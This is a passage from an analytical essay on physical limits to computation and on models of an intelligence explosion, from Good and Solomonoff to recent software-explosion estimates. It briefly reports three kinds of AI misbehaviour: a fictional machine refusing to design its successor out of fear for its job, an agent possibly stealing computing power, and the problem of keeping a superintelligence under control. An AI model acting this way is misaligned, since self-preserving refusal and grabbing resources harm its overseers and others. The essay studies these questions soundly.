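k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38×10⁻²³ joules per degree. At room temperature (300 K) the minimum is 2.9×10⁻²¹ joules, so a joule of energy can pay for 3.5×10²⁰ erasures.

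Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, explains why erasing information produces heat. Under the basic laws of physics, two different states never become the same state, so information does not vanish. If a computer erases a bit and keeps no copy, the information goes into the random motion of molecules, and more random motion means more heat.

Von Neumann had suspected that every logical operation must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. Landauer found that this is true only of irreversible operations, those whose inputs cannot be worked out from the output. AND is irreversible because three different pairs of inputs all give the output 0, while NOT is reversible because each output has only one possible input. In 1973 Charles Bennett showed that a computer can carry out any calculation using only reversible steps, and engineers have since built reversible circuits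 that waste much less energy. Landauer's minimum therefore applies to nearly all computers now in use, but not to every possible computer. Some erasure is still hard to avoid, because correcting an error means erasing the wrong bit. Cooling the computer does not help on Earth, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the cooling saves.

### What a kilogram can compute and store

Lloyd then asked how fast a computer could run if engineers could overcome every practical difficulty. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/(2E) to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, 1.05×10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each logical operation involves such a change, so the computer can perform at most

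2E/(π·ħ)

operations per second. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9×10¹⁶ joules, which allows 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second. Parallel processing does not raise the total, because dividing the energy among more components slows each one in proportion.

To reach this limit, a computer would have to turn its entire mass into energy and control the resulting plasma at about 600 million degrees. Even with fewer than one error in ten billion operations, correcting the errors would release 4×10²⁶ watts, roughly the output of the Sun. Lloyd's figure for ordinary matter is lower, at 10⁴⁰ operations per second, assuming each of the 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram holds one bit that can change 10¹⁵ times a second.

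Memory has a separate limit, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein derived. A system with radius R and energy E can hold no more than

2π·R·E/(ħ·c·ln 2)

bits, where c is the speed of light. For one kilogram within a radius of one metre this is 2.6×10⁴³ bits. Ordinary objects come nowhere near it: Lloyd estimates that a kilogram in a volume of one litre could hold only about 2×10³¹ bits. A black hole does reach the Bekenstein bound, but a black hole of one kilogram is so small that its bound is only 3.8×10¹⁶ bits, about five million gigabytes.

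### Why more space doesn't restore exponential growth

A civilisation that had filled its planet with the best possible computers could still expand to other stars. Nothing travels faster than light, so after t years the volume within its reach is at most

(4/3)·π·c³·t³

A volume that expands at constant speed grows as the cube of time, so its growth rate is 3/t, where t is the number of years since the expansion began. The volume grows at 3% a year after 100 years and at 0.3% after 1,000. Doubling it requires a 26% larger radius, which takes 26 years when the expansion is 100 years old and 260 years when it is 1,000 years old. The expansion could match the 49% annual growth of today's AI chips only while it was less than eight years old, when even light would have reached only a handful of stars.

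Computing power within the sphere can grow faster for a while if the computers use only a small part of the matter they have reached. Once they use all of it at the best possible efficiency, they can add computing power only by reaching more matter, so it grows as the cube of the sphere's radius.

*Universal Limits on Computation* (Krauss and Starkman, 2004) shows that even cubic growth does not continue forever. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so galaxies beyond a distance of c/H, where H is the rate of expansion, recede faster than light. That distance is about 14 billion light-years. A machine that leaves now can travel only half that far if it is to send energy home, so it can collect energy from only an eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which loses on average seven-eighths of its energy. That leaves about 3.5×10⁶⁷ joules for the entire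 future.

The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature for space, about 3×10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero. Krauss and Starkman divide the available energy by Landauer's minimum at that temperature, which limits all future computing in any one place to

π·Ω_m·c⁵/(64·ħ·G·H²·ln 2) = 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits

where Ω_m is matter's share of the universe's energy and G is the gravitational constant. They conclude that Moore's law can last at most 600 years. Reversible computing might seem to offer a way around this, and in an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, they admit that almost heat-free computing would in theory allow infinitely many calculations. But they argue that a mind with a finite memory must eventually erase something to make room.

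### Where a 2026 chip stands

Nvidia's newest AI chip, Rubin, performs 3.5×10¹⁶ operations a second on 4-bit numbers in training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. Nvidia's specification for a data centre with 40,000 of these chips lists 1.4×10²¹ operations a second on 100 megawatts. That is 1.4×10¹³ operations per joule, including the power for cooling and networking.

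The table compares Rubin with each limit. The first two rows use the rate from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The other rows assume that one chip weighs a kilogram and that its speed and memory rise by 49% a year, in line with performance per dollar.

| Limit | Value | Gap from Rubin | Years at today's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional silicon | 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule | 340 times | 17 |
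| Landauer, one bit per operation | 3.5×10²⁰ operations per joule | 25 million times | 51 |
| Lloyd, ordinary matter | 10⁴⁰ operations per second | 3×10²³ times | 135 |
| Bekenstein, radius of one metre | 2.6×10⁴³ bits | 10³¹ times | 180 |
| Lloyd, all mass as energy | 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations per second | 1.5×10³⁴ times | 197 |
| Krauss and Starkman | 1.35×10¹²⁰ bits in total | 10⁹⁶ times one year's work | 550 |

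These figures are rough, but large errors in the gaps change the number of years only slightly. For example, a 4-bit operation involves many elementary logical steps. If it erases 30 bits instead of one, silicon reaches Landauer's minimum in 40 years instead of 51.

The silicon limit in the first row comes from Ho and colleagues, who added up the energy a chip loses in switching transistors and in charging the wires between them. Each switch must use at least ten times Landauer's minimum, or random heat will flip the transistor, and an operation on 4-bit numbers takes somewhere between 30 and 3,000 switches. Charging a wire takes C·L·V² of energy, where C is the capacitance per unit length, L the length and V the voltage. The wires are probably the tighter limit, because their capacitance per unit length has hardly changed in 15 years and a practical chip is unlikely to work below about 0.1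 volts.

Since nobody knows the best achievable value of each quantity, Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew values at random from plausible ranges. The typical result was 4.7×10¹⁵ operations per joule, 207 times better than the H100 and uncertain by about a factor of five either way. At 40% improvement a year, a factor of five takes about five years. Silicon therefore has perhaps 12 to 22 years of improvement left at the current rate, which would end at about the time of Kurzweil's Singularity.

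### Do the limits matter this century?

Kurzweil himself addressed the question of physical limits. According to his models, computing would not approach them this century, but they would become an issue within a couple of centuries. This is about right for Lloyd's limit, which computing would reach in nearly 200 years at today's rate of improvement.

But his own curve is much steeper than today's rate, and on that curve the reply is wrong. A $1,000 computer weighing a kilogram would reach Lloyd's limit for ordinary matter in 2075 and the limit of 5.4×10⁵⁰ operations in 2090. If it draws a kilowatt and erases only one bit per calculation, it would reach Landauer's minimum in 2043, two years before he expects the Singularity. Kurzweil's curve and his claim that the limits are distant can both hold only if computers are almost entirely reversible.

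Kurzweil could answer that a new technology will replace silicon just as silicon replaced the vacuum tube. Ho and colleagues allow for this, since their limit does not cover reversible, optical or analogue designs, or chips that combine memory with processing. Three-dimensional circuits, Kurzweil's favourite candidate, are less promising. They put more transistors in a given space and shorten some of the wires, but heat still has to leave through the surface, so every added layer makes a chip harder to cool. Of these technologies, only reversible logic could get below Landauer's minimum, and engineers would have to redesign chips from scratch to use it.

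Kurzweil's forecast depends heavily on a successor to silicon. He expected a $1,000 computer to match the whole human race in 2049, but even with perfect silicon, that computer would draw about 21 gigawatts. All the world's AI data centres had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

Electricity also limits how cheap a calculation can become. An H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity over five years, a tenth of its 2023 price. So if efficiency stopped improving, even free chips would make calculations only 11 times cheaper. Ho and colleagues think this could put AI training beyond a certain size out of reach.

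Manufacturing limits are already slowing the shrinking of transistors, one of the old sources of progress. The most advanced chips place their transistor gates about 48 nanometres apart, and in the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, this falls only to 38 nanometres by 2037. That would fit 1.6 times as many transistors into the same area, while doubling every two years for fifteen years would fit about 180 times as many. Designers have made up for some of this by using shorter numbers. Rubin is almost nine times faster with 4-bit numbers than with 16-bit ones, but designers can't shorten numbers much further. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* also notes that a single company in Taiwan makes almost all AI chips, so that company's factories limit the supply regardless of what physics allows.

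Total computing power has kept growing despite this because buyers have spent so much more on chips, but spending and energy use have limits too. If chip sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year while efficiency improves by 40% a year, AI would need as much power as people now use for everything in about 11 years. Spending that grows by 68% a year would rise from half a percent of world output to all of it in about the same time. Long before then, growth in spending would have to slow to roughly the pace of the economy. That slower growth would be enough in Kurzweil's model, because his fitted curve requires the resources for computing to grow by only about 1.2% a year. But performance per dollar has fallen behind his curve even while spending rose by about 68% a year, so it is unlikely to catch up once spending slows.

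## Good's ultraintelligent machine: an explosion in design ability

The growing quantities so far have mostly been things that take up space or use power, such as people, goods and chips. I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, described a feedback in which the growing quantity is skill at designing machines. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. His argument takes one paragraph and divides into four steps:

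1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. The date was wrong, but parts of the design he expected look more plausible now. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn language as a child does, without its builders first having to solve every problem about meaning.

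### How much, and how fast

The first three steps are true almost by definition, but the fourth needs more support. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) provides some in *The Singularity*. He reasons that a machine better than people at design can improve on the best machine people can design. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a better machine than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and so on.

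Each machine in Good's sequence is more intelligent than the one before, but the total gain may be small. If the first machine designs one that is 10% more intelligent, the next improvement is 5%, and each later improvement is half the one before, then no machine is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first. Good doesn't say how much each improvement helps with the next.

Good also doesn't say how long each improvement takes. Suppose every improvement is 10% and the first takes a year. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many fit into ten years. If each takes a year, a 1,000-fold rise takes 73 years. If each takes 10% longer than the one before, the same rise takes about 10,000 years. In the growth equation, the exponent p is slightly above 2 in the first case, 1 in the second and 0 in the third. All three cases are consistent with Good's paragraph.

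Good came closest to giving a number when he answered B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that it was pointless to build a machine as intelligent as a person, because making people in the usual way is easier. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, then "at double the cost" it could probably be ultraintelligent. He gave no evidence that twice the equipment would produce so large a gain.

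### A better program on the same machine

To find a name in an unsorted list of a million, a computer has to check about 500,000 entries on average. If the list is in alphabetical order, the computer can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name and repeat, which takes at most 20 checks. The second method is about 25,000 times faster on the same computer, using the same power.

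Good's explosion in design ability could happen because a design is information, and a better one need not use more material. His claim therefore differs from claims of runaway growth in population or output. The objection that physics forbids infinite growth barely weakens his claim, which requires only machines far more capable than people.

But Good's examples were mostly about hardware. He mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it fears for its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself gradually "by acquiring new equipment". He also estimated that simulating all of a brain's neurons would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per neuron. Chalmers, writing 45 years later, thought software was the bigger obstacle and that extrapolating hardware trends was a poor way to predict when AI would arrive.

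### Chalmers's version and its obstacles

Chalmers makes the argument more cautious and easier to test. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, unless something prevents it, AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. The explosion could therefore take several decades.

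To support the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely. Some philosophers deny that an ordinary computer can do what a brain does, but he points out that the argument allows any kind of artificial machine. He also measures intelligence entirely by behaviour, so the argument doesn't depend on whether such a machine would be conscious.

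The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Programmers can usually improve a program, unlike parents, who can't have a more intelligent child by trying harder. If the only way to build AI were to copy a brain exactly without understanding it, people might reach the human level and be unable to go beyond it.

The third premise rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in a designer's intelligence produces a proportionate increase in the intelligence of what it can design. This fills the first gap in Good's argument. But the thesis leaves out time, so it does not by itself determine whether growth reaches a singularity in finite time, is exponential, or is slower.

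Chalmers considers several ways in which the thesis could fail. There may be an upper limit to intelligence. Improvements may shrink with each generation, as in the sequence that stopped at 21%. Or intelligence may increase without design ability, so that a more intelligent machine is no better at building its successor. A disaster could also interrupt the process, or people or machines could choose not to continue it. Chalmers regards a failure of proportionality as perhaps the most promising objection. He replies that small differences between minds often make large differences to what they design, as a comparison of Turing with an average person suggests. This is some evidence for large returns at the human level, but it doesn't show that they persist for ten or twenty generations.

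### Yudkowsky's question about returns

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restates the problem as one of investment. A mind can work on getting more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which let it do more thinking. The question is how much extra thinking each unit of invested thinking yields, and whether that rate of return persists when the mind reinvests the gains.

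He introduces the idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. This k is unrelated to the constant in the growth equation. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out, and if it is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. In Fermi's reactor, k reached 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes.

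The neutron count took as long as two minutes to double because about 0.6% of the neutrons came from slow secondary decays instead of directly from splitting atoms. If k had been 1.0006 without those late neutrons, Yudkowsky notes, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. So a reaction's speed depends on both of the quantities that Good left out, the gain per generation and the time per generation. If both stay constant, growth is only exponential, however large k is. A finite-time singularity would require the gain to keep growing or the generations to keep getting shorter.

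Yudkowsky describes three cases. In the first, which he calls a fizzle, returns are logarithmic, as in many search problems where each equal gain in performance takes many times more computing than the last. If a million units of work yield log₁₀(1,000,000) = 6 units of improvement, reinvesting those 6 raises the yield to only 6.000003. In the second, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy, and AI gradually raises the growth rate over months or years. In the third, k is far above 1, and a machine improves quickly by rewriting its software or getting more computers, without waiting for new chip factories.

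Yudkowsky's main evidence for the third case comes from human evolution. If each step up in intelligence were exponentially harder than the last, evolution should have taken far longer to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans than from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not take ten times as long. He also argues that science and agriculture made people richer without letting them improve their own brains, for instance by speeding up their neurons. He therefore expects a machine that can make such improvements to itself to advance much faster than human civilisation has.

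The first point is evidence against the fizzle, at least between the ape level and the human one, but it is weaker evidence for an explosion. Brains roughly tripled in size over the period, so they gained hardware as well as a better design, and the fossil record cannot separate the two. It also doesn't show whether the next steps above the human level are easy. Yudkowsky himself notes that the evidence may be biased, because only a species whose evolution went well would be around to examine it. Sandberg thought that long historical series can probably neither support nor refute an intelligence explosion, and in 2010 he found a "notable lack of models" of one.

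### Solomonoff's growing research community

One early model does give a date. Ray Solomonoff, who had attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting where AI research began, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science as well as people. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, uses two equations:

dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

Here c is the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on AI researchers. At R = 1, a year's spending would buy a second community as large as the human one at the starting price. The constant A is (ln 2)/4 = 0.1733, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years when only the human community is working on it.

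Each equation feeds the other. Cheaper computing buys more machine researchers, and more researchers make computing cheaper. Dividing the first equation by the second gives dc/dx = R/(A·c), so A·(c² − 1)/2 = R·(x − 1). Substituting this back leaves one equation for c:

dc/dt = A·(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large the squared term dominates, so p is 2 and c reaches infinity at a finite date. To find the date, let a = A/2 and b = R − A/2. If b is positive,

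T = arctan(√(b/a))/√(a·b)

(If b is negative, the formula uses its absolute value and the inverse hyperbolic tangent instead of b and the arctangent.) The time to infinity is 4.5 years for R = 1, 11.0 years for R = 0.1 and 21.4 years for R = 0.01. Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51, and Sandberg repeats these figures, but the errors are too small to affect the argument. Cutting the spending by a factor of 100 makes the time to the singularity less than five times as long.

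Solomonoff preferred R = 0.1, the value used in the table. He guessed that hardware equal to one human brain cost $10 million in 1985, so enough for ten thousand brains would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, the same amount of hardware would cost about $100 million by 2025, and spending $10 million a year would give R = 0.1.

| Size of research community | Years after start | Time for computing per dollar to double | Computing per dollar |
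|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 years | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 2 years | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 5 months | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 2 weeks | 8,700 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | none | infinite |

Good did not believe the last row, but he thought a 100-fold rise very likely. He compared it to a century of discoveries, from relativity to the digital computer, arriving in one year.

No machine in this model needs to be smarter than a person. Chalmers calls the process a population explosion because the number of artificial researchers grows while each stays at the human level. Solomonoff suspected in an afterthought that the model understated the effect, since the parts of one large machine could share ideas far more fully than scientists can by talking. He also thought his hardware estimate might be 3 to 10 times too low, which would make the model overstate the effect.

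### What Solomonoff's equations never run out of

The model holds spending constant but requires computing to get cheaper without end. Solomonoff identified this as the critical assumption and admitted that beyond the next few technologies he was relying on faith in past performance. Suppose computing could become only 340 times cheaper after the start, which is about the gap between a 2026 chip and the estimated limit for silicon. The community would reach that limit after 10.4 years, when it was 20 times its original size. From then on its growth would be linear, though still huge, at 34 human communities a year.

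The equations also leave out factories, and they assume that chips are available as soon as someone pays for them, electricity is always available and machines never wear out. These simplifications are tolerable for most of the eleven years when R = 0.1, but with R = 1,000, or 100 billion dollars a year on Solomonoff's figures, the model reaches infinity in two months, before a manufacturer could build a new plant.

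In this model, improvements also never get harder to find. A is constant, so each researcher adds the same percentage to computing power per dollar whether or not easy improvements remain. Ten times as many researchers always make ten times as much progress, no matter how much of each other's work they duplicate.

### Speed and intelligence

A mind can become faster without becoming more intelligent. Chalmers calls self-reinforcing growth in processing speed a speed explosion, and notes that it could happen with or without an intelligence explosion. He quotes a 1996 example from Yudkowsky in which computing speed doubles for every two years of work the designers experience. When machines do the designing, each doubling speeds up the designers too, so the next takes half as long, as on the p = 2 curve, and all the doublings together take four years. Chalmers adds a 10% gain in intelligence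 per generation. After ten generations, 34 hours before the four years are up, the machines would be 1,024 times faster but only 2.6 times more intelligent. If the process stopped there because the design cycle could not get any shorter, it would have been almost entirely a speed explosion.

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on mathematical definitions of intelligence, examined the difference in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). He considered a society of minds running on computers and asked what people inside and outside it would notice as the computers sped up.

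If everything inside speeds up by the same factor, including clocks and thoughts, those inside notice nothing unusual about themselves. In the example above, they still measure two years for each generation and twenty years for all ten. However, the outside world seems to them to have slowed down. At 1,000 times normal speed, one day outside lasts nearly three years for them, and waiting for an answer from a person becomes impractical.

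People outside, by contrast, see inventions arrive faster and faster until they can no longer follow them and contact breaks down. Hutter adds that efficiently compressed information looks like random noise to anyone who doesn't know the code, so outsiders may eventually see only a growing mass of computers giving off heat. They could measure the computers' speed but would struggle to tell whether the minds inside had become more intelligent.

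This makes it important to define "more intelligent." Chalmers assumes that a machine's intelligence can be given as a number on a scale, but whether growth counts as exponential can depend on the scale. For example, if a quantity doubles every year, its logarithm rises in a straight line. A claim about accelerating intelligence therefore needs a scale tied to something observable, such as how long a machine takes to finish a given piece of research.

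### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that machines could reach the human level, and doubts only that they would then improve fast enough for long enough. He quotes a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is 1,000 times higher after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs very strong evidence, and that showing it to be physically possible is not enough. This objection is fair against Bostrom's model, but has less force against someone who expects a tenfold improvement and then a slowdown. That is a much smaller claim, though such an improvement could still put machines well ahead of people.

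His most concrete objection is that good ideas become harder to find, as in Jones's version of Kremer's equation. Regulators in the United States approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014, but only because firms spent far more on research. The improvement per unit of research fell 18-fold.

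Solomonoff's equations can show how much this decline would delay a singularity, or whether it would prevent one. If chip performance doubled every two years, as Thorstad describes Moore's law, it doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years. An 18-fold fall in research productivity is then a fall of about 13% per doubling. If A falls by 13% each time x doubles, the singularity for R = 0.1 comes after 14.5 years instead of 11.0. It disappears only if A falls by half or more at each doubling.

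So diminishing returns of the size Thorstad cites are compatible with an explosion, as long as progress keeps supplying more researchers. Progress in chips did not do this, because people had to train every engineer and cheaper chips did not produce more of them. But productivity in designing chips is not the same as productivity in designing intelligence, so the returns to AI research have to be measured separately.

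Thorstad also argues that bottlenecks may slow growth. If machines do 90% of the work of research instantly but the remaining 10% takes as long as before, research becomes only ten times faster. If machines also learn to do half of the remaining work instantly, research becomes 20 times faster. An explosion requires the part of the work that machines cannot speed up to shrink toward zero, and no general argument about intelligence shows that it will.

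His argument from limited resources is strong against an explosion that needs ever more chips, money and power, but weaker against one driven by better programs. Yudkowsky answers that an intelligent agent, unlike a pile of uranium, will look for ways around an obstacle, and might buy or steal computing power. That could work well for one machine, but it doesn't help machines as a whole, because stolen computers add nothing to the world's supply.

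### The complexity brake and the need for experiments

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves raised a related objection in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further and the more complicated their theories have to become. Allen called this the complexity brake. He thought it would apply above all to understanding human intelligence, a step he considered necessary for building such intelligence in software.

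Kurzweil replied that the brain cannot be as complicated as it looks, because the part of the genome that describes it compresses to about 25 million bytes. That figure leaves out the living cells and years of experience a genome needs to produce a working mind. A better reply is that engineers have not needed a full theory of the brain. They have trained large neural networks to use language without first explaining how people do it, much as Good expected. Allen's complexity brake may still slow attempts to improve these networks by understanding them, particularly if nobody knows why a given design works.

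Another objection is that thinking alone cannot produce much new knowledge, because someone has to test ideas against the world. A drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, whoever designs it. Defenders of the idea of an intelligence explosion reply that a more intelligent scientist chooses better experiments and learns more from each. That is true only up to a point. Suppose a million hypotheses are equally likely and each experiment gives a yes or a no. A poor strategy may need hundreds of thousands of experiments to find the right hypothesis, while the best one needs about 20. No scientist, however intelligent, can reliably find it with fewer. If each experiment takes a year and depends on the previous result, finding the answer takes 20 years.

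This limit is serious in medicine but matters less in mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. AI research lies in between, because its experiments run on computers. Faster computers speed up the experiments, but the experiments need the same chips as the AI systems doing the research.

### A ceiling on minds and a ceiling on chips

Critics who say that intelligence has a limit may mean that intelligence itself has a maximum that no mind could exceed, even with unlimited hardware. In noughts and crosses the maximum is low. Many children already play perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw against them. Hutter's mathematical measure of intelligence also has a maximum, reached by an ideal agent that no real computer could run. We can't tell from either example how far above human ability the limit lies in science or engineering. Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to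 be anywhere near what physics allows.

Alternatively, there may be a limit to how much intelligence a given amount of hardware can support. The search program that needs 20 checks is already at a limit of this kind, because no program that works by comparing names can guarantee fewer. A machine that improved only its software would eventually reach such a limit, and would then need more or better chips. The human brain gives some idea of how high the limit might be. It runs on about 20 watts, so a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Physics therefore permits the brain's efficiency, but silicon chips may not be able to match it.

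If no mind could be much more intelligent than a person, Good's explosion would fail, but Solomonoff's could still go ahead because it needs only large numbers of human-level machines. If software reached its limit on existing chips, both explosions could continue only as fast as people and machines could build new chips.

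## AI research on a fixed stock of chips: the software intelligence explosion

Solomonoff's research community grows because computing keeps getting cheaper. In a newer version of the argument, the hardware stays fixed. AI systems would take over the work of AI researchers, then find ways to run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, producing a software intelligence explosion. Whether this is possible depends mainly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much researchers can achieve without extra computing power for experiments.

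### Three loops with different delays

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) distinguishes three ways in which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems do the work of an AI company's technical staff. They improve training algorithms, produce training data and refine finished models, and the improved models then do this work better. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of semiconductor companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials and build and run the chip factories.

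The last column of the table shows the room for growth in effective compute. A tenfold gain in software efficiency raises effective compute as much as a tenfold increase in chips.

| Loop | Main delay | What it needs besides AI labour | Chance of accelerating by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Existing chips and their power supply | About 50% | 10¹² times |
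| Chip technology | Many months to refit factories and print chips | Physical experiments, existing factories | About 65% | 10⁶ times |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Robots, raw materials, energy | About 80% | 10⁵ times, or 10¹⁴ with all the Sun's output |

The percentages are rough judgements that exclude the effects of regulation and conflict. The slowest loop has the highest probability because copying is simpler than inventing. This loop grows at least exponentially until materials run short, like an economy that can build its own workers.

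The odds for chip technology are based on the historical record, in which each doubling of research effort produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. This is consistent with the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. If progress was steady while productivity fell 18-fold, research effort must have risen 18-fold, or 4.2 doublings. Chip performance doubled about 21.5 times over the same years, or about five times for each doubling of effort.

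Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip research or chip production, because software work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect training data from their own staff. Chip research depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and automating factories would require advanced robots. The software loop would therefore probably run for some time on roughly the chips that exist when it starts.

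### Why efficiency can replace extra researchers

The mathematics begins with Charles Jones's equation from the discussion of Kremer's model, with 1 − β in place of φ and a new exponent, λ, on research labour:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 52% if λ is 0.6, because researchers get in each other's way or make the same discoveries. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.5, the percentage growth that the same researchers achieve halves each time efficiency quadruples.

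With a constant number of human researchers and β above zero, growth is slower than exponential. But once AI can do all the research, the amount of labour depends on the software itself. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, labour is then the computing power devoted to research, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which software uses it:

L = C·A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

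dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent p is 1 + λ − β. It is above 1 whenever λ is greater than β, so efficiency can reach a singularity even if C never changes. If λ is 0.6, β is 0.4 and software efficiency initially doubles every six months, then p is 1.2 and the singularity is 3.6 years away. Twice as many chips would shorten that to 2.4 years. If β were 0.8 instead, p would be 0.8 and no fixed number of chips would produce a singularity.

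Researchers usually express the condition through the returns to research, r = λ/β, which must exceed 1. If research effort grows steadily, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so they can estimate it from the record of human research. But r alone doesn't determine the date of a singularity. It is 1.5 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 and when λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2, but in the second case p is 1.1 instead of 1.2 and the wait is twice as long.

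*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the condition with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so the same chips can then run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after it 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the later doublings take only three and 4.5 papers, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and infinitely many would fit into eight months if the pattern continued. Progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the one before.

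Software progress can be fast at first even if it fizzles out. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that this is comparable to a year of recent progress from software, better chips and higher spending combined.

The equation describes growing efficiency, so it is closer to Solomonoff's population explosion than to Good's argument about ever more intelligent designers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls it a labour explosion and suggests treating it as a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. (It also objects to treating improvement as continuous when each new model takes time to build.)

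### Estimates of the returns to research

The best data on r come from Epoch AI, which compared the growth of efficiency with the growth of research in several fields. For image recognition, it counted the people who published relevant papers and measured how much less computing power it took each year to train a system to a given standard. Eth and Davidson collect the results.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
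|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning by trial and error, data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |

Most of these fields are weak evidence about modern AI, because logic solvers and linear programming rarely use neural networks, and the chess programs that Epoch AI studied didn't use them either. Image recognition is the most relevant field, and the range for its estimate includes values above and below 1. That estimate also measures the compute needed to train a system, whereas the equation uses the compute needed to run one. The two fell at about the same pace in an earlier OpenAI study of image recognition, so this difference may not matter much.

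*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) starts from the 1.4 for image recognition and makes five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Cheaper training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies improve models after training too | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers lose the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
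| Ideas get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because large corrections in opposite directions nearly cancel. One of these, the doubling in the first row, is a compromise between about 1.7 from small machine learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without the doubling, the same steps end at 0.6, and progress slows down from the start. The stated range for r, from 0.4 to 3.6, fairly reflects that the evidence doesn't settle whether the software loop would run away.

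### How large and how fast

To turn r into a forecast, Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This multiplies research labour by 900, but progress speeds up by much less because researchers duplicate work and still need computing power for experiments. Estimates of the speed-up in software research from surveys and simple models are mostly between 10-fold and 28-fold, though one survey had only five respondents. Davidson and Houlden use a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because earlier and weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements.

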